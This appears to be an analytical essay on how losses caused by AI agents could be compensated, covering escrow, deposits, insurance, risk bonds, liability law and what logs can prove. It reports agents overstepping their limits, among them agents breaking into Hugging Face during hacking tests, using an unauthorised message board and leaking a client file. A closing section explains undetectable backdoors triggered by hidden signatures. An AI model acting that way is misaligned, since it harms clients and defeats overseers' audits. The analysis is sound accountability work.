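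For each job, the user estimates the risk from 100 past results, with some error, and buys cover if the expected loss exceeds the premium. The underwriter demands more collateral for riskier jobs and sets the premium at its expected loss after collateral, plus a markup.

With no markup, 44.6% of users bought cover, and the average user loss was 61% lower than without underwriting, but the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. A 10% markup kept it solvent. At a 100% markup, only 12.6% of users bought cover, and the reduction in losses fell to 24%.

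These reductions look better than they are because they leave out the premiums. With no markup, premiums are set to equal the underwriter's expected payouts, so users as a group roughly pay for that part of their protection themselves. The rest comes from the business agents' collateral.

Hua and colleagues conclude that stricter terms generally protect the underwriter, and often users too, but discourage participation. The simulation assumes this drop in participation for business agents. A business agent has a 90% chance of accepting a tiny collateral demand, falling steadily to 10% if it has to lock up the full value of the job. If it refuses, the user goes ahead without cover half the time and otherwise cancels. So when the underwriter demands half the value, 50% of jobs go ahead with collateral, 25% go ahead without cover and 25% are cancelled. Cancelled jobs can't fail, which helps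 to explain why failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the markup.

The researchers also varied how sharply collateral rises with risk. Their figures suggest that a larger share of users bought cover when more collateral was required, although the researchers say the opposite. Take-up was highest, at 30.1%, in a setting that requires half the job's value as collateral at a 15% risk of failure, and lowest, at 10.6%, in one that requires almost none at that risk. A likely reason is that more collateral lowers the premium.

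The underwriter did worst when it failed to recognise risky jobs. It charged too little, so take-up rose to 82%, and it finished $67,483 in debt. User losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the test, but only because the simulation assumes that an insolvent underwriter keeps paying. Hua and colleagues rightly warn that take-up is a poor measure of whether the system is healthy.

### Repair first, then payment

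Andy can be repaid in money, but a company whose agent deletes its customer records mainly wants the records back. In Recourse, the system described in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, the provider has to say in advance how it would repair the damage, and a deposit pays only for what the repair doesn't fix.

Before the agent may act, the provider registers a contract that specifies the action, the data it may affect, the method of repair, the evidence required and a formula for the payout. One sample contract covers deletions from a database. The repair is to restore a snapshot (a saved copy). The payout, capped at $1,000, depends on how many records are still missing and how long the database was down. The provider locks up $10,000.

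Suppose the agent mistakenly deletes 10,000 of a shop's customer records. The previous night's snapshot restores 9,700, but the other 300 were new that day. If the contract pays $2 per missing record and $5 per minute of downtime, and the database was down for 20 minutes, the shop can claim $700. Anyone can dispute the claim during a set period by putting up a bond. If nobody does, a program on a blockchain pays the shop, whether or not the provider agrees.

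A claim can take this automatic route only if the company hosting the database signed the record of what happened, or if anyone can check that record from public data. If only the provider's software signed it, the claim goes to an arbitrator.

### What the Recourse tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse mostly on simulated database errors. They report that it reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% (± 12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that checks permissions and repairs what it can but pays no compensation.

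In one test of Recourse, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 deleted records to 2,470, through both payouts and prevention. Payouts covered 1,198 of the 2,530 records that make up the difference. The other 1,332, slightly more than half, were never deleted because Recourse let fewer damaging actions run.

An ordinary escrow account run by a single company did exactly as well, because the researchers gave it the same payout rule. The blockchain also prevents the company from refusing to pay or blocking a dispute. That could matter a great deal to a shop in conflict with its provider, but these tests couldn't measure it.

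Bindschaedler and colleagues also ran 60 tests on their own machine with real software, including a database, a code repository and an imitation of a cloud service. Recourse blocked 19 of the actions for exceeding the permitted scope, and repairs roughly halved the harm from the other 41. But all the receipts came from the researchers' own software, so under Recourse's rules every claim would have gone to arbitration. Nobody has yet shown the automatic route working with evidence from an independent database company.

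The blockchain fees for a claim are also uncertain. An undisputed claim would cost about six cents at the test network's gas price. At a much higher price that the researchers use as an illustration, it would cost $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 maximum payout.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Recourse excludes stolen or published data, payments that nobody can reverse, physical damage and harm to reputation. Providers can't avoid this exclusion by capping the payout in the contract. Bindschaedler and colleagues would require strict approval before an agent takes any action that could cause such harm.

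The law firm's leaked file falls into this class, so VAI would pay for the leak but Recourse would not.

The exclusion seems too broad for payments. If an agent sends $500 to the wrong person, the transfer may be irreversible, but the loss is easy to measure and a deposit could cover all of it. ARS is designed for such losses.

### Insurers with access to the logs

A small provider may not have $10,000 to lock up. Hu and Chen suggest that an insurer, which could itself be an AI agent, put up the deposit in return for premiums. The provider lets the insurer inspect agent logs that clients and the public don't see. Because the insurer's own money is at risk, it has a reason to check the agent before covering it and to monitor it afterwards. Specialist insurers might each check one kind of risk, such as manipulation or overspending, and the insurer putting up the main deposit could rely on their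 findings.

A user who suffers a loss files a claim and posts a small bond. The insurer inspects the logs and pays or refuses. If it refuses, the user can post a further bond, which the insurer must match, and a verifier decides. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

Hu and Chen prove that under certain conditions agents will behave honestly and insurers will pay every valid claim. The insurer's deposit must be at least as large as the loss. The agent's deposit plus the value of its future business must exceed what it could gain by misbehaving, a condition similar to the one on payouts in VAI. The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. They present the idea as a design pattern and have not built or tested it.

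They acknowledge that insured agents may take more risks, that the riskiest agents will be the most eager to buy cover, and that an insurer and an agent could collude. Inspection may help with the first two problems. If the agent is an opaque model, though, an insurer that reads every log learns only how it has behaved so far, and the provider could change the model the next day.

### Who decides that a task failed?

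Lichtenberg quotes Wenyue Hua as saying that ARS makes user protection deterministic rather than probabilistic. This is true of the payment, which depends only on the verdict. But ARS leaves the verdict to the evaluator, who can be wrong. The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that everyone learns the true outcome.

In the currency exchange, the evaluator's main evidence is a bank receipt. If Andy asked only for an exchange by Friday, a receipt showing a terrible rate would satisfy the agreement. He could protect himself by setting a minimum rate, but such a criterion is much harder to write for a slide deck that has to persuade investors.

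Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a proposed standard for escrowed jobs, lets a single evaluator, who may be the client, decide whether to approve the work. A client who has already received her slides could then get her money back by rejecting them, or by doing nothing, because the fee returns to her if the evaluator doesn't act before the deadline. An evaluator who favours the business agent could instead approve a blank deck. The evaluator can also be a program, which removes the favouritism but works only for results that a program can check.

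In an example from the same proposal, an agent swaps one digital currency for another, using capital the client hands over at the start. If the evaluator rejects the result, the client gets the fee back, but the new currency returns to the agent and no step returns the client's capital. Without an underwriter or collateral, the client would lose that capital even if the evaluator was right to reject the result.

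VAI's verifier applies only rules that a program can check, so it avoids some of these problems but misses many violations.

Recourse relies on outsiders to dispute false claims, so doing so must be worthwhile for them. Suppose a claim is backed by a $100 bond, which a successful challenger wins. The challenger must also risk $100 and spend $20 checking the evidence. It can expect to profit only if it is more than 60% sure that the claim is false ($0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 100 - 20 = 0$). For small claims, the bond may not cover the cost of checking. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated exaggerated claims that nobody challenged, the uncompensated loss rose about fivefold.

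In Hu and Chen's design, the insurer that would have to pay a claim is the first to rule on it, and it can see logs that the user can't. The user can appeal, but the risk of a wrong verdict may put her off. Say she has lost $50, the bonds are $20 each and the verifier charges $100. She gains $70 if she wins the appeal and loses $120 if she doesn't. If the verifier gets three cases in ten wrong, a user with a valid claim can expect to gain $13 by appealing. If it gets four in ten wrong, she can expect to lose $6.

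### The cost of locking up money

A provider that behaves well gets its deposit back, but it can't use the money in the meantime. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of AI agents, gives an example in which an agent must lock up $376,259 to take part in a $100,000 project. At 5% interest a year, one day costs about $52:

$$\$376{,}259 \times \frac{0.05}{365} \approx \$52.$$

That is small compared with the deposit but large compared with the $0.10 to $1 the agent might spend on running its model. Locking the money up for 30 days would cost about $1,550. A start-up that borrows at 15% would pay three times as much as a company that borrows at 5%. *AgentCity* concludes that only operators with cheap capital could sensibly take on such work.

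Recourse's deposits are smaller but stay locked for as long as the agent is in use. Its five sample contracts require $87,500 in total, which costs $4,375 a year at 5%. Together they would pay at most $8,750 if each had one claim. The deposit is set at ten times the maximum payout to cover about ten claims at once. In simulations, it covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. Most of the time, however, the money sits unused. As Bindschaedler and colleagues increased the deposit, the share in use fell from 67% to 3%.

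An insurer can reduce this cost by covering many agents from one pool of money, as long as the agents don't all fail at once. Hu and Chen point out that agents built on the same model may share weaknesses, in which case the pool needs to be much larger. This doesn't establish whether commercial insurers will take on that risk.

Larger deposits can make honesty less attractive. If a day's work pays $40 and locking up the deposit costs $52, an honest agent loses $12. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, identifies this possibility but assumes that the cost of locking up a deposit never exceeds the fee, so it leaves open how agents would behave in that case.

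## Losses larger than the deposit: insurance, risk bonds and liability

A provider with a $10,000 deposit and no other assets loses the same amount whether its agent causes $20,000 of damage or $20 million. Insurance and risk bonds can cover larger losses with other people's money, but only if a contract or liability law requires someone to pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 how firms behave when they can cause losses larger than their assets. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. A safeguard costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $500,000 of harm a year, which is well above its cost. But the firm can't lose more than $10 million, so the safeguard would save it an average of only $5,000 a year. If the firm cares only about money,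 it won't buy the safeguard, and will take only as much care as if the worst possible loss were $10 million.

In symbols, the firm chooses its spending on care, $x$, to minimise

$$x + p(x) \times \min(L, A),$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of an accident, $L$ the loss and $A$ the firm's assets. The total cost to everyone is $x + p(x) \times L$. The two are the same only if the firm could pay for the whole loss.

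The firm also has little reason to insure itself. Full cover would cost at least $1 million a year, the expected loss, while the firm's own share of that loss is only $10,000. Nearly all of the premium would protect other people. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory, but the effect on the firm's behaviour depends on what the insurer can see and how much it covers:

| Insurance | What the firm saves each year by using the safeguard |
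|---|---|
| None | $5,000 |
| $1 billion, and the insurer can see whether the firm uses the safeguard | $500,000 |
| $1 billion, and the insurer can't see this | Nothing |
| $50 million, and the insurer can see it | $30,000 |

The firm saves more than the safeguard's $100,000 cost only in the second row. In the third row, the victims would at least receive their money, but the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and has nothing of its own at risk, so it has even less reason to be careful than a firm with no insurance.

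A deposit avoids the need to watch the firm, but it would have to be at least $200 million to make the safeguard worthwhile, twenty times what the firm owns. Even for a richer firm, locking up that much at 5% interest would cost $10 million a year. Insurance, if anyone will sell it, is therefore much more practical than a deposit for rare and very large losses.

### An insured voice agent

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 11 February that it was the first company with a live insurance policy for AI voice agents based on a certification called AIUC-1. Its customers use the agents to answer calls, make sales and book appointments. The certification comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that one founder was among Anthropic's first employees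 and another had been chief operating officer of METR.

Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes the certification process for ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs first works out what its agents can do and fixes gaps in their safeguards. AIUC then attacks the working system to provoke false answers, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate, which lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, including one for activity logs, and 130 detailed controls. Half the controls are mandatory, and whether the rest apply depends on what the agent does.

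ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, based on real failures of AI systems. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed the agents' robustness but doesn't say how many the agents failed. If the tests were a random sample of real calls, even passing all of them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about one call in 2,000. AIUC's tests are deliberately harder than ordinary calls, so the real rate could well be lower, but they can't include attacks that nobody has thought of. An insurer also needs to know how much each failure would cost.

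The public documents describe the tests in much more detail than the policy. ElevenLabs gives one example of an insurable risk, an agent that tells a customer something false, but its announcement doesn't state the payout limit, the exclusions or the insurer. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups, puts AIUC's limits at up to $50 million and lists false answers, data leaks, intellectual property claims and faulty tool actions among the risks it covers. This is AIUC's general offering, and ElevenLabs' policy may differ. A business that uses these agents can't tell from the announcement whether the policy would pay in full if a thousand agents gave the same wrong answer on the same day.

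Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly, so it has a reason to be strict.

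That answer depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and keeps a commission, but it is not a licensed insurer, and a licensed partner such as Beazley pays the claims. If so, AIUC would lose future commissions and perhaps its partners after a run of bad claims, but the insurer would bear most of the immediate loss. The insurer's own checks on AIUC may therefore matter more than AIUC's incentives.

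### What other insurers exclude

AIUC and a few other specialists sell cover for AI, but some larger insurers are trying to avoid it. S&P Global cites a Financial Times report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover without a conspicuous AI exclusion, by narrowing definitions and revising standard wording.

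Older policies can be just as uncertain because insurers wrote them with human hackers and human errors in mind. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* argues that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it is far from clear whether an agent's own actions would count as a covered event under a cyber policy. Chubb's guide for risk managers advises buyers to check whether AI-generated text counts as an "instruction" under a crime policy. If an attacker tricks an agent into sending him $100,000, the answer could determine whether the insurer reimburses the company.

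Insurers have too few past losses to set prices with confidence, and the known cases vary enormously. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* mentions a $365,000 settlement by iTutorGroup over discrimination in 2023. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion. Neither case helps insurers much in pricing the risks of agents. The authors, for example, sued over how Anthropic had obtained half a million books, which has little in common with a fault in an agent. Car insurers can predict next year's claims from millions of similar accidents, but an insurer of agents has few comparable incidents, and the developer may replace the model several times before the policy expires.

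Specialist insurers are using tests and controls instead of claims history. AIUC ties the price and availability of cover to the results of its audits, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its rival Armilla AI sells policies backed by the Lloyd's of London market and includes an independent assessment of the customer's AI system with each one. Armilla offers $25 million or more of AI cover per organisation, and a partnership with the insurer Chaucer adds $10 million of cyber cover. The broker Lockton has warned that insurers may price transactions differently when agents make them without effective human safeguards (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

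These limits would be ample for most office mistakes, but they would not give the firm that might cause a $1 billion loss enough financial reason to install the $100,000 safeguard. Even with a $50 million policy and a perfectly informed insurer, the firm would save only $30,000 by installing it.

### AI risk bonds

Investors could provide cover that insurers won't by buying AI risk bonds. These proposed bonds are modelled on catastrophe bonds, which insurers have used since the 1990s to pass on hurricane and earthquake risk. A developer sells the bond, and an escrow account holds the investors' money. If an event defined in the bond's terms occurs, some or all of the money goes to victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest. Because the full sum is in escrow from the start, victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

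The interest rate, or yield, is supposed to reflect how dangerous a system is. Suppose a developer sells a one-year bond for $100 million, safe investments pay 5%, and investors lose everything if the event occurs. If investors put the chance of that at 2%, they need a yield of about 7.1% to match the safe return on average. At a 10% chance, they need about 16.7%. The developer with the more dangerous system would pay nearly $10 million a year more for the same protection, so it could save money by making its system safer.

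Real investors usually want something extra for taking a risk. The designers of AI risk bonds include this in an economic model, in which the yield settles where

$$(1-q)(1-e^{-aR}) = 1-e^{-ar}.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that investors lose their money, $r$ is what a safe investment returns per dollar (1.05 in the example), $R$ is what the bond returns if nothing goes wrong, and $a$ measures how much investors dislike risk. A higher $q$ requires a higher $R$. If $q$ reaches $e^{-ar}$, no yield is high enough and nobody buys the bond. The model also implies that developers can lower the yield by disclosing more about a system, because investors then think an extreme result is less likely.

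The result on disclosure assumes that new information makes investors more certain without making them more pessimistic, which won't always be true. Investors who learned that a developer's agents had been using an unauthorised message board would presumably demand a higher yield, so the developer would have a reason not to disclose it. The designers want independent auditors to rate each developer, but accept that auditors can only judge how well the developer manages risk and can't predict what an opaque model will do.

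A bigger problem is the trigger, the event that costs investors their money. Each developer would define its own, for example sustained false answers where accuracy matters. The designers refuse to prescribe a list because nobody can foresee every way AI might go wrong. They expect investors to punish a developer that chooses too narrow a trigger by demanding a higher yield. But their own equation implies that investors should accept a lower yield, because a narrower trigger makes $q$ smaller and the investors' money safer. A bond that paid only if an agent shut down a national power grid might look very safe to investors but would do nothing for the client whose file went to a newspaper.

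Low yields would therefore be poor evidence of safety unless every developer used the same trigger. A regulator could require a common trigger, but it would miss some unforeseen harms. The regulator would also need a reliable way to tell when the trigger event had occurred. Outside weather stations can measure the wind for a hurricane bond, but an AI developer may hold the main evidence for its own bond, and OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

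It is unclear why a developer would issue a risk bond. The designers write that safer developers would get cheaper financing, but the money sits in escrow, so the developer can't spend it on research or computers. In effect, the developer pays for protection, as it would with an insurance premium. A judgment-proof developer gains little from protecting others and would probably issue a bond only if a law or its customers required one. The case for the bonds is so far theoretical, since the designers used no data.

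### Who owes the money?

Many contracts between developers and their business customers limit what the developer has to pay. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms, for example, cap it at twelve months' fees. If the law firm pays $500 a month and the leaked file costs it $200,000, it could recover at most $6,000 under such a cap. The cap weakens the developer's incentive to take care, much as a lack of assets would. Even a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars has only $6,000 at stake in its contract with that firm, apart from its reputation and any claims the cap doesn't cover.

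Terms may be getting stricter. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The client whose file leaked didn't sign those terms, so they don't normally prevent her from suing the provider. But she would usually have to show the provider was at fault, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the model sent the email.

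In California, under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The law also doesn't require anyone to set money aside. It would help the client against a provider whose only defence was that the AI acted autonomously, but she might still lose on foreseeability.

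The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would extend federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop them.

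OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, so the outcome of a dispute under such a law would probably depend on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. The bill would not help someone harmed by a misdirected email or a bad purchase.

Hawley compares AI agents to other products and argues that companies that design them recklessly should pay for the damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Higher damages wouldn't deter a company that can't pay them. The bill's threat of prison might, because an executive can be jailed even if the company has no money. Murphy stresses this part of the bill.

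The bill is not yet law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on 1 October, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on rogue agents the day before the announcement, several senators wanted more public reporting of incidents but did not agree on what to do next.

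### Should insurance be compulsory?

None of these rules guarantees that the responsible company can pay. A government could require insurance before anyone operates an agent that might cause serious harm, as most countries do for cars. Victims could then claim from a fund even if the provider went bankrupt. Other designs would give the agent's company its own assets, as with A-corps, or have an underwriter cover one job at a time. But a legal minimum would protect people who never chose to deal with an agent.

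Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic reason for intervening. AI agents can do many tasks more cheaply than people can check them, so a firm may profit from using agents' unverified work while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make the firm bear the cost of rare disasters, and they expect insuring the outcomes of agents' work to become a valuable business.

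Insurers could also demand better practice than the law requires. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that they may become private regulators by making cover depend on permission controls, human approval, monitoring and audit trails. An insurer might charge the law firm's provider less if its harness blocked email to anyone not on the list.

The main objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers can reduce it by making the provider pay the first part of each claim, raising its premium after a loss, and inspecting its safeguards. However, an insurer that competes for customers may not want to inspect closely.

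Checking with AI would be cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the checker may share blind spots with the system it checks. An attack that fools both would look like a pass. AIUC already uses AI to run its tests and analyse the results, though people make the final judgment.

Compulsory cover could also shut out honest small providers. If insurers won't cover a type of agent, or only the largest companies can afford the premium, the requirement works as a ban. A ban may be right for an agent that can attack hospitals, but it is hard to justify for one that books restaurant tables. A legislature could set the required cover according to what an agent can do and how many people it serves, though developers and regulators often discover an agent's abilities only after its release.

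### When thousands of agents fail together

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will have fewer than 130 claims in almost every year, so it needs about $30 million beyond the premiums that cover expected claims. At 5% a year, keeping that money available costs about $150 per company.

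Now suppose all 10,000 companies use agents built on the same model, and the risk comes from a single flaw with a 1% chance of making every agent fail in the same year. The expected cost is still $100 million, but in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion. Keeping that much available costs nearly $500 million a year, or about $50,000 per company, on top of $10,000 for expected claims. Most companies would refuse to pay about $60,000 a year for $1 million of cover, and an insurer that charged much less would probably go bankrupt in the bad year.

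Real losses will fall somewhere between these cases, because companies use models for different tasks and with different safeguards. But a certification scheme can make those safeguards more similar. ElevenLabs' platform already meets up to 75% of AIUC-1's requirements for its customers. The property website Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. A shared platform makes good safeguards easy to adopt, but a weakness in it could lead to claims from many certified companies at once.

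An insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on one model, or pass some of the risk to other insurers. But those insurers may depend on the same few models. AI risk bonds would bring in money from a much larger pool of investors. They might work less well than hurricane bonds, because a disaster serious enough to trigger several of them could also lower the value of technology shares the same investors own.

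Governments could cover the largest losses, as some do for nuclear accidents. They have more money than any insurer and can raise taxes afterwards. But if they promised to pay without charging for the risk, developers would keep the profits from dangerous systems while taxpayers bore the losses. A government could charge developers a fee based on risk, but it would face the same shortage of data as private insurers.

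For the worst harms, the insurer is judgment-proof too. An insurer with $5 billion in assets that covers a possible $1 trillion loss can lose only $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to charge for the rest of the risk or to insist on safeguards that would reduce it. If an agent helped start a pandemic that killed millions, no payment could bring them back, and the companies and courts that were supposed to arrange compensation might no longer function. To prevent losses on that scale, a government would have to require the safeguards directly or forbid the agent.

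## What the mechanisms guarantee and what they cannot verify

Each of these systems and laws offers a guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions and against certain kinds of misconduct. A-corps and AI risk bonds are still proposals, and the EU's logging duties do not yet apply.

| System or law | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Protects against | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
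| A-corp registry | Company payments and contracts lead to a registered key and a human owner | Banks and platforms check credentials | Owners who disown an agent's acts | Acts done without showing a certificate |
| AP2 mandates | A purchase fits the conditions somebody signed | The approval screen shows the user what she is signing | Compromised shopping agents, dishonest merchants | Whether she wanted this product |
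| China's sealed identities | A court can trace an agent to a verified person, while shops never see the name | The two agencies join their records only on lawful orders | Fraudsters, prying platforms | What the agent did, and who really runs it |
| Binding Agent ID | The registered code ran | The identity check is sound | Key thieves, altered harnesses | How the language model reached its answer |
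| EU AI Act logging | High-risk systems keep logs for at least six months | Companies keep them honestly | Careless providers and deployers | Whether anyone changed the entries |
| Hash chains and tree logs | Later changes are detectable | An outsider holds a recent hash and checks it | Log keepers who edit afterwards | False or missing entries |
| PeerReview | Faults that affect honest computers lead to proof or lasting suspicion | Deterministic programs, and an honest witness for each computer | Dishonest computers in a network | False readings from the outside world |
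| Verifiable agent insurance | A fixed payout if the trace breaks a rule or goes missing | The recorder covers every tool, the verifier is honest and the reserve has money | Providers that alter or withhold logs | Rules that need judgement |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Escrow for the fee, and cover for funds at risk | The evaluator is right and the underwriter solvent | Business agents that fail or steal | Quality that the agreement doesn't define |
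| Recourse | Repair, then money for the remaining damage | The host signs the record and someone disputes false claims | Providers that refuse to pay | Leaks and harm to reputation |
| AIUC-1 with insurance | The agent went through set tests, and an insurer pays covered claims | The tests resemble real use | Providers that can't pay alone | Attacks that nobody tested |
| AI risk bonds | Money in escrow for a defined event | Someone can tell when the event occurs | Insolvent developers | Harms outside the definition |
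| California's AB 316 | Defendants can't blame the AI's autonomy | The victim can find a defendant with money | Companies that blame their software | Cause and foreseeability |

All of these arrangements still require trusting somebody. A law firm that doesn't trust its provider's log can rely on hashes, but an outsider has to keep them. The firm has to trust a verifier if it wants an automatic payout, and an insurer to stay solvent if it wants cover for a larger loss. A victim who looks up an agent's owner has to trust the registrar.

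Moving trust to another party is still useful if that party has less reason to cheat, or if cheating would require several parties to collude. But a victim may need every party to do its job. Suppose a payout requires a correct register, a complete log, an honest verifier and a solvent payer. If each requirement is met 95% of the time, and failures are independent, all four are met only about 81% of the time ($0.95^4$).

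### What a finite log can decide

Even a complete and accurate log can't settle whether a program obeys some kinds of rule, because it covers only the beginning of the program's run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an endless sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state) and a rule as the set of runs that obey it.

A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. "Never email a stranger" is one, if "stranger" means anyone except Alice. Suppose the email assistant leaves this log:

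1. 15:38: opened the client's file.
2. 15:39: emailed Alice.
3. 15:40: emailed the newspaper.

The third entry settles the matter, because nothing the assistant does later can undo the breach. In symbols, if a run $\sigma$ breaks a safety property $P$, then

$$\exists i \;\; \forall \beta: \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. If the log had ended at 15:39, it would have shown only that the assistant hadn't broken the rule yet.

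A liveness property is a rule that some good thing eventually happens, such as "every client eventually gets a reply". Suppose the log shows that a client's question arrived on Monday at 09:00 and that the assistant had not replied by Friday. It might still reply next week, so the log doesn't refute the rule, and neither would a log that ran for another year. Every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation that obeys a liveness property:

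$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta: \; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

A deadline solves this problem. "Reply within 24 hours" is a safety property, and the assistant breaks it at 09:00 on Tuesday. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same point about access to a shared resource, where a log can refute a promise of a maximum wait but not a promise that nobody will wait forever. However, the evidence for a missed deadline is the absence of an entry, so the verifier needs a reliable clock and a complete log. Proving that the assistant emailed the newspaper takes only one genuine entry.

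Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule of this kind combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "book me a flight for under $300" means never paying $300 or more (safety) and eventually booking a flight (liveness). An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety part. A provider whose deposit backs only safety rules could therefore keep it while running a useless agent, so customers should also ask for deadlines.

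Schneider also shows that safety properties are the only ones a mechanism can enforce if it just monitors a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and harnesses that block email to strangers work this way. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

### Rules that one run cannot settle

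Suppose the assistant negotiates a settlement and knows the lowest sum its client would accept. The firm promises that the assistant's replies to the other side won't depend on that sum. Here are two possible runs:

| | Secret minimum | Question from the other side | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | $50,000 | Is your client in a hurry to settle? | Yes, fairly |
| Run B | $500,000 | Is your client in a hurry to settle? | Not at all |

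Neither reply mentions the minimum, and either log would look harmless on its own. A reader could notice the possible leak only by comparing the two logs, but a real negotiation produces only one of them.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use the word "hyperproperty" for a rule about the whole set of runs that a system could produce. One of their examples requires a system to look deterministic to outsiders:

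$$\forall t, t' \in T: \; t[0] =_L t'[0] \Rightarrow t \approx_L t'.$$

Here $T$ is the set of possible runs, and $=_L$ and $\approx_L$ mean "looks the same to an outsider". If two runs look the same at the start, they must keep looking the same, whatever the secret is.

Another of their examples is a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. They count it as obeying the rule that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A second program always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the rule. A log containing a single output of 1 doesn't show which program ran.

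Language models make the comparison harder because they choose words partly at random. The replies in runs A and B might differ by chance, so an auditor would have to repeat both runs many times. If the assistant answered "yes" 60% of the time with one minimum and 50% with the other, the auditor would need about 390 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. This is practical for someone who can run the model, but not for an opponent who has only the original emails.

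The job applicant who suspects discrimination has the same difficulty. Her entry in the employer's log can show that the system ranked her low, but not whether it would have ranked her higher if she had belonged to another ethnic group. To find out, an auditor would need to compare many applicants or resubmit her application with only her ethnicity changed. The logs that the EU AI Act requires could therefore be more useful to an authority that collects thousands of entries than to an applicant who obtains only her own.

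Sometimes a stricter safety property can replace a hyperproperty. Schneider describes a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule without comparing runs, but an assistant that must read files and answer emails couldn't do its job under it. The firm could instead give the negotiation to a separate agent that never receives the minimum. It is easy to check that this agent never opens the settlement file, and this protects the minimum as long as the agent can't learn it another way.

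### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A thousand clean sessions are good evidence about the next one if it resembles them. But a rare trigger may change a model's behavior. If the trigger occurs in one session in a million, an auditor who runs 10,000 typical sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Someone who trains a model can also choose a trigger that no auditor will find.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to control the model's decisions, and keeps the key. It can then sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The changed digits act as a digital signature that a hidden part of the model checks.

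"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a trainer can add a backdoor, activated by a digital signature hidden in the input, to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). An auditor who can only submit inputs and observe the outputs cannot practically find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the auditor has realistic computing power.

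Logs give only limited help against this backdoor. If the bank logged a triggered application, it could see the wrong decision, but it couldn't use that example, or even a hundred like it, to make a trigger for a different application.

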